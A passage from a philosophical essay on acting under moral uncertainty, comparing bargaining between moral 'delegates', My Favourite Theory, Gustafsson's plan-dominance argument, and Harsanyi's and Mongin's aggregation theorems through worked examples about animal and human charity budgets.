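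The agent is equally torn between Peter Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Shelly Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much. Counting a giraffe as 1 on both views, the options score as follows:

| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Split the bricks | 0 | 0 |

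Dividing the bricks in proportion to credence is the worst option on both views. Tossing a coin between the delegates' favourites is better, with an expected score of 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. But both delegates prefer blocking neither shaft, which scores 16 and 8. It scores higher because it saves 6 giraffes and 12 canaries, while the coin toss saves 5 and 10 on average.

This contract also has to be binding, because if Singer's delegate wins the coin toss, it would rather save the canaries, for a score of 20, than keep to the agreement and get 16.

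A single maximizer wouldn't toss the coin either, but it might not choose the compromise of blocking neither shaft. With equal weight on the two columns, saving the canaries averages 12.5 and blocking neither shaft averages 12. The maximizer blocks neither shaft only if a point on Kagan's view gets between 1⅓ and 3 times the weight of a point on Singer's. So an agent can avoid this waste without adopting the weights a maximizer starts from.

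### What the delegates need to know

To make a deal within one decision, the delegates need to know how each of them ranks the possible deals. Using the Nash product also requires knowing the relative sizes of each delegate's own gains, but it doesn't require a common scale across delegates. Kaczmarek and colleagues show this by multiplying all of one view's values in Procreation by ten. Every product becomes ten times as large, so nets still come first.

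For a loan, the delegates also need forecasts of what money will accomplish later and some assurance that the borrower will repay. The commenter who proposed saving and borrowing warned that the AI-risk delegate might grow more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm-animal budget, promising to repay once it was less alarmed. This would weaken the protection that separate budgets were supposed to give the farm-animal view in case the AI-risk view was badly wrong. The farm-animal delegate could ask the borrower to say in advance what evidence would make it less alarmed, but working out such predictions would take a lot of new research.

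Lloyd's property-rights approach is another market between delegates, with both trades and loans. The delegates' shares include the agent's working time, and their contracts can cover future decisions. In one of his cases, the agent gets 100 units of a resource now and 100 later, and must spend each batch when it arrives. The good that matters most on one view is available only now, and the good that matters most on the other is available only later. Without a contract, the outcome is worth 750 on each view. With a contract that gives one delegate all of the first batch and the other all of the second, it is worth 1,100 on each. Delegates can also trade work for money, for example when one wants the agent to do climate research and the other wants it to donate to global health.

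Lloyd assumes that the delegates share the agent's evidence about the world, although each is certain that its own moral view is true. They don't have to measure their gains, because his rule uses only their rankings of the deals. It starts with the deals that every delegate would accept and that can't be improved for one delegate without hurting another. It then picks the deal whose lowest ranking by any delegate is highest. For Sempere's loan, this again gives $145,000. The rule is hard to apply because a contract about today's budget may depend on every choice the agent expects to face. Lloyd accepts that his theory is complicated and suggests that agents could use a rougher procedure in practice.

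Lloyd's treatment of new evidence is harder to accept. In another case, a second budget of 100 has a 20% chance of arriving, and one delegate fears what the other would do with its half. The worried delegate gives up its share of today's budget in return for control of about 25 of the other's 50 units if the second budget arrives. This raises the worried delegate's expected result from 0 to 35.7 and the other's from 100 to 114.7. But Lloyd holds that if the money arrives, the agent should follow the contract the delegates would have made had they known it was coming, which gives the worried delegate control of only about 5 of the other's units.

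Lloyd's reason is that an agent shouldn't be bound by outdated evidence or credences. But this undermines the insurance. On his figures, the worried delegate's expected result falls to about −33, which is worse than having no contract. The delegate signs only because Lloyd's model assumes that delegates expect strict enforcement.

### Helping with a rare opportunity

Open Philanthropy suggested a simpler rule, the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, an agent should give up a modest amount of good on one plausible view if doing so achieves an unusually large amount of good on another.

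In Open Philanthropy's example, a funder has $100 million. Cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and the best ordinary human charities improve one human-year for every $500. If a chicken-year counts 0.5% as much as a human-year, the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective. Then the funder gets a chance to improve 2 million human-years for $1 million. This is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the ordinary human charities, but only 40% as cost-effective as the campaigns. A single maximizer with these weights would turn it down. Under the principle, the funder takes it, at a cost of 1% of the money for chickens.

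With equal fixed shares, the human delegate could pay the $1 million itself. The principle matters more when the opportunity costs more than the delegate has. No one has to repay the money, so the arrangement works like mutual insurance, in which each delegate helps with the others' rare opportunities and expects help with its own. The delegates need to know what counts as ordinary on each view, but they don't need an exchange rate. Open Philanthropy admits that it is unclear how to apply the principle, and each delegate would have a reason to present its own projects as outliers.

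Sempere finds the principle inelegant and would rather use consistent relative values. In this example, those would lead to the same spending only if the funder valued a human-year at between 500 and 500,000 chicken-years. It would then take the rare opportunity and spend the rest on chickens. At the example's rate of 200 chicken-years per human-year, it would pass up the opportunity.

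## Can every moral view reject the agent's plan?

My Favourite Theory is safe from the money pump that exploited the voting agent, which is partly why Gustafsson and Torpman defended it in 2014. Gustafsson withdrew much of that defence in 2022. His paper *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* describes a case in which the rule leads the agent to follow a plan that is worse, on every view it has credence in, than another plan it could have followed. This happens without a trader being involved, and it also happens to an agent that splits its decisions between views.

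### Waiting for news about morality

The agent starts with a credence of 1/2 in each of two moral views. It knows that a newly published paper contains a compelling argument for one of them, but it doesn't know which. Reading the paper will raise its credence in the favoured view to 1/2 + e and lower its credence in the other to 1/2 − e, where e is less than 1/4. The agent will then choose between two options, "up" and "down", with these values:

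| | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, if the paper favours view 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Up, if the paper favours view 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Down, in either case | 4 | 4 |

Under My Favourite Theory, the agent goes up whatever the paper contains, because up is worth 5 rather than 4 on the view it then finds more credible.

Before the agent reads the paper, always going up can have a lower expected value than always going down on both views. Take e = 0.1 and suppose that view 1 is right. The probability that the paper favours view 1 and view 1 is right is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing by the 0.5 probability that view 1 is right gives a 0.6 probability that the paper favours view 1, given that view 1 is right. Always going up therefore has an expected value of (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 1) = 3.4 on view 1 and, by symmetry, on view 2. Always going down has a value of 4 on both. For other values of e, always going up has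 an expected value of 3 + 4e on each view, which stays below 4 until e reaches 1/4.

Gustafsson thinks an adequate rule must never do this. According to his principle, theory-conditional plan dominance, an agent should not follow a plan if another available plan has higher expected value on every moral view the agent has credence in. Each expected value is calculated on the assumption that the view in question is right. Moral uncertainty doesn't excuse breaking the principle, because the agent knows that always going down does better in both columns of values, even though it doesn't know which column is right.

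One could object that the agent gives the paper an even chance of favouring each view, so the calculation should use 0.5 instead of 0.6. This method, called imaging, makes always going up even worse, worth only 3 on each view. Gustafsson rejects imaging because it would also count against agents that maximize expected choiceworthiness. In his example, the paper raises the favoured view's credence to 3/4. Going up is worth 5 on the favoured view and 1 on the other, and going down is worth 2 and 6. After reading the paper, a maximizer goes up, for an expected 4 against 3. Imaging gives always going up 3 on each view and always going down 4. With probabilities that take the paper's evidence into account, the maximizer's plan is worth 4 on each view, more than always going down.

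### Letting each view decide some of the time

Gustafsson argues that the problem affects every rule that avoids comparing stakes across views. Without such comparisons, we can say only that the two views disagree about a single choice between up and down, and that one view has slightly more credence. He finds it hard to see what a conscientious agent could do except follow the more credible view. A defender of splitting could instead let each view's delegate decide with a probability equal to the agent's current credence in that view.

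Gustafsson doesn't consider this rule, so the following calculation is an extension of his example and not part of his paper. With e = 0.1, the values on view 1 are:

1. If the paper favours view 1, that view's delegate decides with probability 0.6 and goes up, and the other delegate decides with probability 0.4 and goes down. The expected value is (0.6 × 5) + (0.4 × 4) = 4.6.
2. If the paper favours view 2, its delegate goes up with probability 0.6, which is worth only 1 on view 1. The expected value is (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 4) = 2.2.
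3. If view 1 is right, the paper favours it with probability 0.6, so the lottery as a whole is worth (0.6 × 4.6) + (0.4 × 2.2) = 3.64.

View 2 gives the same result. In general, the sum is (1/2 + e)(4.5 + e) + (1/2 − e)(2.5 − 3e) = 3.5 + e + 4e², which is below 4 for every e below 1/4. The lottery beats following the favourite view, but always going down beats the lottery on both views. If up and down are projects that share a budget, and value rises in proportion to spending, fixed shares give the same figures, with 60% of the money replacing a 60% chance.

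The delegates can't fix this by trading once the agent has read the paper. Up and down are the only options, and moving towards either one helps one delegate and hurts the other. For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each delegate a lottery ticket and let the delegates make contracts before the draw, but here there is no contract that both would sign. In their version without randomness, the agent takes whichever option is most likely to win the draw. That option is always up here, so the agent is back at 3.4.

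Here is how the possible plans compare at e = 0.1, by the same method:

| Plan | View 1 | View 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always go up | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Let each delegate decide with a probability equal to current credence | 3.64 | 3.64 |
| Give each delegate an even chance, whatever the paper contains | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Go up only if the paper favours view 1 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Go up only if the paper favours view 2 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
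| Always go down | 4 | 4 |

An agent that divides its decisions evenly and ignores the paper does better on both views than one that adjusts the shares to fit the evidence. If the agent goes up with the same probability q whichever view the paper favours, the plan is worth 4 − q(1 − 4e) on each view, so any q above 0 lowers its value. But under a rule based only on credences and rankings, q = 0 would mean always siding with the less credible view, which nobody would defend.

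The loss from splitting doesn't really depend on moral news, either. Even if the paper were worthless and e were 0, the lottery would be worth 3.5 on each view. Each delegate gains 1 for its view when it wins the draw in one situation, but that view loses 3 when the other delegate wins in the other. Sempere's fixed yearly budgets lose value for a similar reason, with two years in place of two possible situations.

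### When the options don't depend on the news

Gustafsson accepts that it may seem unrealistic for the agent's options to depend on which view the paper supports, and gives a second version without this feature. The agent first reads the paper, and then a separate random event gives it one of two choices with equal probability. In one, going up is worth 7 on view 1 and 1 on view 2. In the other, these values are swapped. Going down is worth 6 on both views in either choice.

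An agent that follows its favourite view now goes up only when that view is the one that gains. On view 1, this plan is worth an average of 6.5 if the paper favours view 1, since the agent gets 7 or 6, and an average of 3.5 if it favours view 2, since the agent gets 6 or 1. With e = 0.1, the plan is worth (0.6 × 6.5) + (0.4 × 3.5) = 5.3, compared with 6 for always going down. In general, the plan is worth 5 + 3e, which is below 6 when e is less than 1/3.

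Splitting does worse than following the favourite view. If each view's delegate decides with a probability equal to the current credence in that view, the average on view 1 is 5.3 after favourable news and 4.7 after unfavourable news, so the plan is worth (0.6 × 5.3) + (0.4 × 4.7) = 5.06. In general it is worth 5 + 6e² (again an extension of Gustafsson's example), which stays below 6 until e is about 0.41. Credence in the favoured view would have to rise to about 91% for proportional lotteries to avoid the objection, compared with 83% for following the favourite view.

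### Rules that put every view on the same scale

Some philosophers try to give each view equal influence without claiming to know how its values really compare with another's. Gustafsson applies three such rules to the first example:

- The Borda rule, borrowed from voting theory, scores an option on each view by the number of options it beats minus the number that beat it, and weights the scores by credence. At e = 0.1, going up scores (0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × −1) = 0.2 and going down scores −0.2.
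- Normalized expected value stretches each view's scale so that the best option counts as 1 and the worst as 0. Going up scores 0.6 and going down scores 0.4.
- Variance normalization makes the spread of values equal on every view, measuring spread by the average squared distance from the mean. With only two options, it gives the same choice as normalized expected value.

An agent that uses any of these rules always goes up, so its plan is worth 3.4 on each view. The agent goes wrong by rescaling the views separately at each choice, so view 1's gain of 1 in one situation counts as much as its loss of 3 in the other, even though both are measured on view 1's scale.

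To avoid this problem, an agent could set each scale once, using all possible options, but there seem to be infinitely many of these, which leaves most Borda scores as infinity minus infinity. Total utilitarianism also has no best possible option, because one can always imagine a happier world. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord suggested weighting the possible options by the agent's fundamental prior credences, the credences it would have before any evidence. Gustafsson finds it implausible that past priors should determine what the agent ought to do now. An AI agent could store such a scale, but an agent that adds up credence-weighted values on permanently fixed scales is a single maximizer.

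Another fix is to rescale over whole plans instead of single options. In the table of plans above, each view's values run from 2.8 to 4.6. If 2.8 becomes 0 and 4.6 becomes 1, always going down scores 0.67 on both views and always going up scores 0.33, so the agent makes the right choice. Gustafsson objects that the agent's choice after reading the paper then depends on options it would have had if the paper had favoured the other view. This violates decision-tree separability, which says that only what can still happen should matter and which his money pumps assume.

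Bradley and Stefánsson would disagree, since they allow an agent to care about what could have happened. Gustafsson answers by supposing that both moral views are forms of consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes. Lost chances then don't matter on either view, so a defender of splitting would have to build concern for them into the decision rule.

### Sticking to the plan

The agent can also avoid the problem through resolute choice, which means keeping to an earlier plan. Before the agent reads the paper, the best plan on view 1 is to go up only if the paper favours view 1, and the best plan on view 2 is the reverse. Always going up isn't the best plan on either view, so a resolute follower of My Favourite Theory would never adopt it.

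Gustafsson has two objections to this. First, a resolute agent ignores new moral evidence, which doesn't seem conscientious. This objection is weaker if the plan is always to go down, because the agent considered both possible results of reading the paper when it compared the plans. Second, the agent has to treat one moment as special, and he sees no reason to judge plans from that moment forever.

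The second objection is harder to answer. Suppose the agent keeps comparing whole plans but uses its updated credences. Whichever view the paper favours, the agent follows that view's best plan and goes up. To avoid this, it has to keep using its initial credences. Lloyd doesn't let past credences bind an agent, so on his theory, even if both delegates had agreed before the news to go down, their agreement would lapse afterwards.

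### What a fixed exchange rate achieves

A single maximizer never ends up with the dominated plan. Suppose its exchange rate is w, so that it treats a point on view 2 as worth w points on view 1, and take e = 0.1 again. If the paper favours view 1, going up gains 1 point on view 1 and loses 3 on view 2, so the agent goes up only if 0.6 > 0.4 × 3w, that is, if w is below 1/2. If the paper favours view 2, the agent goes up only if 0.6w > 0.4 × 3, that is, if w is above 2. No value of w meets both conditions. An agent that used a rate of 0.4 in the first situation and 2.5 in the second would go up both times, so Gustafsson's guarantee holds only if the exchange rate stays the same.

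He also argues that any particular rate is arbitrary. One proposal, based on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, derives the rates from the agent's overall judgements about its options. If these judgements satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory and respect every ranking on which the moral views agree, they can be represented as expected values in exactly one way. But many sets of judgements meet these conditions, and the theorem gives no reason to choose one over another.

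Another proposal is that all moral views measure value on one universal scale. Gustafsson replies that there could then be two versions of utilitarianism that rank everything identically, but with every difference in value twice as large on one as on the other. The usual arguments for utilitarianism support both versions equally well, so the agent has no reason to favour either. How it divides its credence between them is therefore arbitrary, and so are its choices.

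Even so, Gustafsson concludes that maximizing expected value with arbitrary rates might be the best approach available. He leaves open the alternative that rationality requires certainty about morality, but admits that this isn't very helpful to someone who is uncertain.

Defenders of splitting can't avoid the dominance argument by denying that values can be compared across views. If we multiply all of view 2's values by 1,000, always going up is worth 3,400 on that view and always going down is worth 4,000, so view 2 still favors always going down. Kaczmarek and colleagues cite Gustafsson's paper only as a criticism of comparisons across views and don't answer the dominance argument.

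A stronger reply would be to let the delegates bargain over whole plans and then hold them to the result, which means giving up Lloyd's rule about past credences. Before the news, both delegates would also vote to replace proportional lotteries with a rule of always going down. But adopting that rule wouldn't commit the agent to a particular exchange rate, because a maximizer always goes down at any rate between 1/2 and 2. Always going down gives each view 4. At a rate of 0.4, a maximizer goes up only when the paper favours view 1, which gives 4.6 to view 1 and 2.8 to view 2. At 2.5, it goes up only when the paper favours view 2, and the two amounts are reversed. Gustafsson's principle permits all three plans.

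## Would a coherent agent put small animals first?

An agent with any fixed exchange rate avoids dominated plans, but the rate also determines who gets the money. If coherence required a rate that favours animals, an agent that gave up splitting would spend nearly everything on shrimp or insects. Harsanyi's theorem, from welfare economics, shows how much coherence constrains the rate.

### Harsanyi's theorem

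Harsanyi wanted to know how a society's ranking of options should relate to the rankings of its members. The theorem in Harsanyi (1955), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also works with moral views in place of the members and an agent in place of the society. It then has three premises:

- Each view's delegate ranks lotteries in line with the four axioms of expected-utility theory.
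- The agent as a whole does so too.
- If every delegate is indifferent between two lotteries, the agent is indifferent as well.

The agent therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the views' values. Mongin (1994) writes this as u = Σ aᵢuᵢ + b, where u is the agent's utility, uᵢ is the utility on view i, aᵢ is that view's weight and b is a constant. These premises alone allow zero or negative weights. All the weights are positive if the agent must also prefer an option whenever some delegate prefers it and no delegate objects.

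Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give a proof that needs almost no mathematics. They use two people and some fruit, but two moral views will do:

1. Score outcomes on each view from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and write the human view's score first. The agent scores (0, 0) at 0 and (1, 1) at 1. Call its score for (1, 0) w and its score for (0, 1) v.
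2. Take the outcome (0.6, 0.4). Compare a coin toss between (0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0) with a coin toss between (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.4). The human delegate expects 0.3 from either toss and the animal delegate expects 0.2 from either, so the agent must be indifferent. Its score for (0.6, 0.4) therefore equals its score for (0.6, 0) plus its score for (0, 0.4).
3. The human delegate is indifferent between (0.6, 0) and a 60% chance of (1, 0) with (0, 0) otherwise. The animal delegate gets 0 either way. So the agent scores (0.6, 0) at 0.6w and, by the same reasoning, (0, 0.4) at 0.4v.
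4. The agent's score for (0.6, 0.4) is therefore 0.6w + 0.4v.

The same steps work for any other pair of scores. They require every combination of scores to be possible. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless because ethics can consider cases that are only imaginable.

Applying the formula to (1, 1) gives w + v = 1, which is the only constraint the premises place on the size of the weights. An agent with w = 0.999 and an agent with w = 0.001 both satisfy every axiom. They make different moral judgements about how good it is to get the human view's best outcome together with the animal view's worst.

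The theorem doesn't separate credence from scale either. Suppose one agent has 90% credence in the human view and 10% in the animal view, and counts a point on each view equally. Its weights are 0.9 for the human view and 0.1 for the animal view. Another agent with 50% credence in each view has the same weights if it counts a point on the human view as worth nine points on the animal view, so the two agents would make identical choices.

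Harsanyi argued that a moral person has to act as if they could compare one individual's gains with another's, just as a rational person has to act as if they assigned probabilities to hypotheses, even with too little evidence to do it objectively. For people, one further premise does fix the weights. Under this premise, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call the Principle of Impartiality, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Everyone's utility then has to go on the same scale.

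Moral views have no obvious equivalent. The agent would need to know which level on one view matches which level on another before it could say that the two views can swap levels without making the outcome better or worse.

### Equal weights and equal shares

Suppose the agent has a budget of 100 and spends h on people and a on animals. The human view values the result at √h and the animal view values it at K√a, where K measures how much more animal spending achieves. Returns diminish on both views. With K = 100 and equal weights, the agent maximizes √h + 100√a.

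The last unit of money spent on people adds 1/(2√h), and the last unit spent on animals adds 100/(2√a). The agent does best when these are equal, which is when a = 100² × h. Animals then get 10,000 times as much as people, or about 99.99 of the 100 units.

Now suppose the agent scores each view from 0 to 1, where 1 is the value the view would get from the whole budget. The agent then divides the human view's values by 10 and the animal view's by 1,000. K cancels, so the agent maximizes √h + √a and gives each view 50. Keeping the original scales and giving the animal view a hundredth of the human view's weight would have the same result.

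| Weight of the animal view relative to the human view | People get | Animals get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99.99 |
| 1/10 | 0.99 | 99.01 |
| 1/100 | 50 | 50 |
| 1/1,000 | 99.01 | 0.99 |

Each row describes a coherent agent that maximizes one fixed sum, so the money pumps that exploit cyclic preferences don't work against it. The exact ratios depend on the square root.

The agent that splits equally still changes its split when the facts change. If a new technique doubles what animal spending achieves, K rises to 200, and the agent moves to 80 for animals and 20 for people. It could rescale the animal view so that K dropped out again, but then its exchange rate would change from one choice to the next. Such changes led several rules to dominated plans in Gustafsson's examples.

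Setting the scales this way can give a minority view less than fixed shares would. With 90% credence in the human view and 10% in the animal view, the agent maximizes 0.9√h + 0.1√a. Animals then get 1/81 as much as people, or about 1.2 of the 100, compared with 10 under fixed shares.

### Why linear returns end the split

With linear returns, there is no such middle ground. In the shrimp case, the multiplier stays at 1,000 however much the agent has already spent. The animal view also puts a small value on the human charity, but this makes almost no difference here. An agent that gives the human view a weight of 0.999 and the animal view 0.001 gets 0.999 from a unit spent on people and 1 from a unit spent on shrimp, so it gives everything to the shrimp. With weights of 0.9991 and 0.0009, it gets 0.9991 and 0.9, so it gives everything to people. It could split its spending only if the two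 values were exactly equal, and then it would be indifferent between all possible splits.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt discuss a donor, James, who can't decide on an exchange rate between reducing poverty and improving animal welfare. Expected choiceworthiness can justify splitting his money only if returns diminish on at least one of the views. They report that many people in his position want to split anyway, and that returns may be linear in some of these cases.

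An agent with a large budget will run into diminishing returns, but these may do little to increase the share that goes to people. In the square-root example, people got only 0.01 of the 100.

Another reply is that the theorem adds up utilities, which needn't be proportional to the amount of good done. Amartya Sen made this objection to Harsanyi's argument for utilitarianism. Suppose the animal delegate thinks that helping 25 animals for sure is as good as an even chance of helping 100 or none. Its utility could then be the square root of the number of animals helped, since √25 = 5 is half of √100 = 10. Each extra animal would add less utility, even if each unit of money always helped the same number of animals. But this reply requires the delegate to be cautious about how many animals it helps. A utilitarian delegate would usually take any gamble that helps more animals on average.

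The logarithmic agent from earlier maximizes 0.9 × log(h) + 0.1 × log(s), where h and s are the amounts of good the two charities do. It splits its budget 90/10 even under linear returns. It satisfies all four axioms, so it must violate Harsanyi's remaining premise, unanimity.

For example, the agent might be offered a gamble in place of its usual plan, which gives people 90 and shrimp 10. With 90% probability people get 109 and shrimp get 1, and with 10% probability the amounts are reversed. The gamble raises the human charity's expected amount to 98.2 and the shrimp charity's to 11.8, so both delegates want it. But the agent's own score, measuring good by the money spent, falls from 4.28 to 3.85, so it refuses. Its score penalizes any outcome in which one side gets almost nothing, even when both sides would accept the risk.

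So the four axioms alone allow splitting under linear returns. If the agent must also respect unanimity about gambles, and each view's utility is linear in spending, it can split only at an exact tie. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept unanimity about outcomes that are certain but reject it for gambles, which would allow the logarithmic agent. Gustafsson's dominance principle counts against that agent, because the agent turns down a plan with higher expected value on every moral view.

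The forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to the design of an AI's utility function. CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal to have an AI do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The post argues that we should probably give up an intuition about equality if it conflicts with the theorem's axioms.

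### Is the agent really free to choose the weights?

None of this yet supports putting animals first, because an agent that puts a low enough weight on the animal view will give everything to people. The best argument for animals is that an agent needs a better reason for choosing its weights than that the axioms allow them.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grant-maker, Abdullah, who is undecided between a version of utilitarianism on which only people matter and one on which all sentient creatures do. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the all-species version and 0 on the humans-only version. The two versions agree about what makes a person's life go well and disagree only about who else counts, so it seems natural to put them on a common scale by matching what they agree on. The only weights left to choose are then the credences.

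The original figures in the shrimp case assign the human charity the same value under both views. On that scale, 10% credence in the all-animals view was enough for the agent to give everything to the shrimp. To cancel the multiplier of 1,000, we would have to divide all of the all-animals view's values by 1,000, including the value of helping people. The agent would then have to hold the strange belief that helping a person matters only a thousandth as much if shrimp matter as it would if shrimp didn't.

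The argument is even stronger if the agent is unsure only about whether shrimp feel anything, because it then has one moral view and an ordinary probability. A 10% chance of sentience makes helping shrimp a tenth as valuable as it would be if they were certainly sentient, and expected-utility theory gives no reason for a further discount. Much of the disagreement about small animals may be about whether they are sentient.

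The argument for a common scale is weaker when the agent is unsure of the exchange rate itself. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a point on the human view is worth 1 point on the animal view, and a 90% chance that it is worth 10,000. With a multiplier of 1,000 and linear returns, the two charities tie when a human point is worth 1,000 animal points.

- If the agent measures everything in human points, an animal point is worth (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.0001), or about 0.1 on average. A unit of money does about 100 human points' worth of good for shrimp and 1 for people, so everything goes to shrimp.
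- If it measures everything in animal points, a human point is worth (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 10,000), or about 9,000 on average. A unit of money does 9,000 animal points' worth of good for people and 1,000 for shrimp, so everything goes to people.

Both calculations use the same probabilities and exchange rates. They differ only in which unit is held fixed, and either choice gives a coherent agent.

If the doubt is about what shrimp experience, there is a good case for holding the human unit fixed, because we know what human pain is like and are unsure only about the shrimp's. Fixing the human unit favours animals. The case is weaker when the views disagree about why anyone matters. A delegate who thinks people matter because they can reason about how to live disagrees with the animal delegate about more than shrimp. The two may not agree on what helping a person is worth, so there may be no common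 unit to hold fixed.

Gustafsson's point about doubled scales applies even to two versions of utilitarianism. An agent can get almost any exchange rate between them if it takes seriously, for example, a humans-only version on which everything matters 10,000 times as much. But this reasoning would also undermine comparisons between views that nobody finds puzzling. For Abdullah's two views, the most reasonable starting point still seems to be that cash transfers have the same value on both. So an agent whose doubts are mostly between views like these would probably put small animals first, provided the cost estimates are right.

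### What if the views disagree about the facts?

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that all the delegates use the same probabilities. But the outlooks that a funder finds plausible often come with factual opinions. The human delegate might put the chance that shrimp are sentient at 20%, and the animal delegate might put it at 80%.

Philippe Mongin showed in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1993) that such disagreements can make unanimity and expected utility incompatible, unless one party gets its way on everything. He proves the result again in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, using a simpler setting in which an insurer consults a panel of experts.

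For example, suppose the agent can promise 100 units of money to hens if shrimp are sentient and to people if they aren't. The human delegate cares only about money for people, the animal delegate cares only about money for hens, and the value of that money doesn't depend on whether shrimp are sentient. The human delegate thinks there is a 20% chance that shrimp are sentient, and the animal delegate thinks there is an 80% chance, so each expects its own group to get 80 units. If the promise were reversed, each would expect its group to get 20. Both delegates prefer the first promise, but only because they disagree about how likely shrimp are to be sentient.

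Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity. His example is a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their richer neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, and the others because they expect it to leave that way of life unchanged. Mongin thinks their agreement gives an outside organization no reason to pay for the bridge.

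If the agent has to respect every such agreement, it needs a single probability p that shrimp are sentient, and no value of p will work:

1. Suppose people will get 100 if shrimp are sentient. The human delegate thinks this is exactly as good as a 20% lottery ticket for the same sum, and the animal delegate doesn't care about either. The agent must therefore be indifferent too, so either p is 20% or the human view has no weight.
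2. Now suppose hens will get the 100 if shrimp are sentient. By the same reasoning, either p is 80% or the animal view has no weight.
3. Since p can't be both, at least one view has no weight.

The agent ends up with the probabilities and values of a single view, which Mongin calls a dictator. The proof would also work for a disagreement as small as 20% versus 21%. It doesn't determine which view becomes the dictator, so the agent could spend everything on animals or nothing on them.

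For two views, Mongin's result needs these conditions:

- Each delegate and the agent maximize expected utility, using their own probabilities and values.
- How good a consequence is doesn't depend on which facts turn out to be true.
- The delegates' probabilities differ, and their values are neither the same nor exact opposites once we allow for different scales.
- The agent prefers one option to another whenever both delegates do.

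If unanimity applies only when both delegates are indifferent, the agent could also want the exact opposite of what one delegate wants. If the agent must side with a delegate whenever the other doesn't object, even a dictator is impossible, because the dictator would sometimes be indifferent where the other delegate had a preference. The agent would then have to be indifferent to match the dictator, but also share the other delegate's preference.

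With three or more views, the result needs a further condition. If no view's values can be built by adding and subtracting multiples of the others', every view whose probabilities differ from the agent's gets a weight of zero. Without a condition of this sort, some cases have no dictator.

### Ways to avoid a dictator

Mongin cautiously prefers to settle the facts separately. The agent would form one probability of sentience and apply unanimity only to how good the possible outcomes are. He reasons that people may have the final say about what they value, but not about facts. He admits that the line between facts and values is blurred, since we think a hole in the ozone layer is bad partly because of scientific findings about it.

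This suits an agent that has one body of evidence about shrimp, since it has no obvious reason to keep two estimates of whether they feel pain. But once it has a single estimate, Harsanyi's theorem applies again, and the agent has to find the weights somewhere else. It also sometimes has to overrule its delegates. If it averages their probabilities to get 50% and gives equal weight to a gain for people and a gain for hens, it is indifferent between the promise about hens and people and the reverse promise, although both delegates prefer the first.

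A less drastic change is to apply unanimity about gambles only when the delegates agree on both the probabilities and the values behind their preference. Mongin found that this restriction removes the need for a dictator. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) mentions a related result by Brandl in which the social ranking is a sum of utilities rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This rescaling would remove K from the square-root example.

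Mongin doesn't think the restriction is enough, because people can agree on a probability and still all be wrong. Suppose an urn contains 10% white balls. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back without telling the other what it was. Someone who drew a white ball thinks there is only a 10% chance that the total number of white balls drawn is even. If both of them report that an even total is unlikely, an observer can work out that both drew white, so the total is certainly even. This is less of a problem for delegates inside one agent, as long as they all see the same evidence.

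The agent could instead give up the condition that a consequence is equally good whatever the facts are. Sentience fits that condition poorly, because relieving a shrimp's injury is worth much more if the shrimp can feel it, which is why the example had to use hens. Without the condition, the agent can maximize the average of the human and animal delegates' expected values, each calculated with that delegate's own probabilities. It then respects unanimity and has no dictator. It acts as if the chance of sentience were 20% when money for people is at stake and 80% when money for hens is at stake.

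Mongin objects to this solution because the agent no longer has identifiable beliefs of its own. When he adds a way to infer its probabilities from hypothetical choices, a dictator can return, though perhaps only for some possible states of the world. The objection has less force if the only goal is to avoid money pumps, since the agent still maximizes a fixed sum and satisfies the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern. But the agent couldn't clearly tell its owner how likely shrimp are to be sentient, and the delegates' relative weights would have to change as evidence came in.

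The problem remains when beliefs are vaguer. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) allows each individual to hold a set of probabilities instead of one. Besides unanimity, it requires that society rank one option at least as high as another only if some individual does too. Under both conditions, society can respect everyone's preferences only if they all assign the same single probability to each event. If they share a set of several probabilities, one individual must be a dictator over both values and beliefs.

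## Does one large bargain differ from many small ones?

An agent that maximizes a sum with fixed weights can usually make its decisions one at a time and reach the same plan as if it had considered them all together. Delegates who bargain often can't, because their agreement depends on how many decisions they discuss at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. A small world is a model of a decision that includes only a few options, and a grander world also includes the agent's other choices.

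### Jenny's two choices

In their example, Jenny has 50% credence in total utilitarianism and 50% in a common-sense view. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to homeless people or to work that reduces the risk of human extinction. On the utilitarian view, killing one is slightly better than letting two die, and extinction risk is a much better use of the money. On the common-sense view, helping the homeless is slightly better, and killing is much worse. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the four combinations these values:

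| | Utilitarian view | Common-sense view |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction-risk work | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction-risk work | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help the homeless | −10 | 10 |

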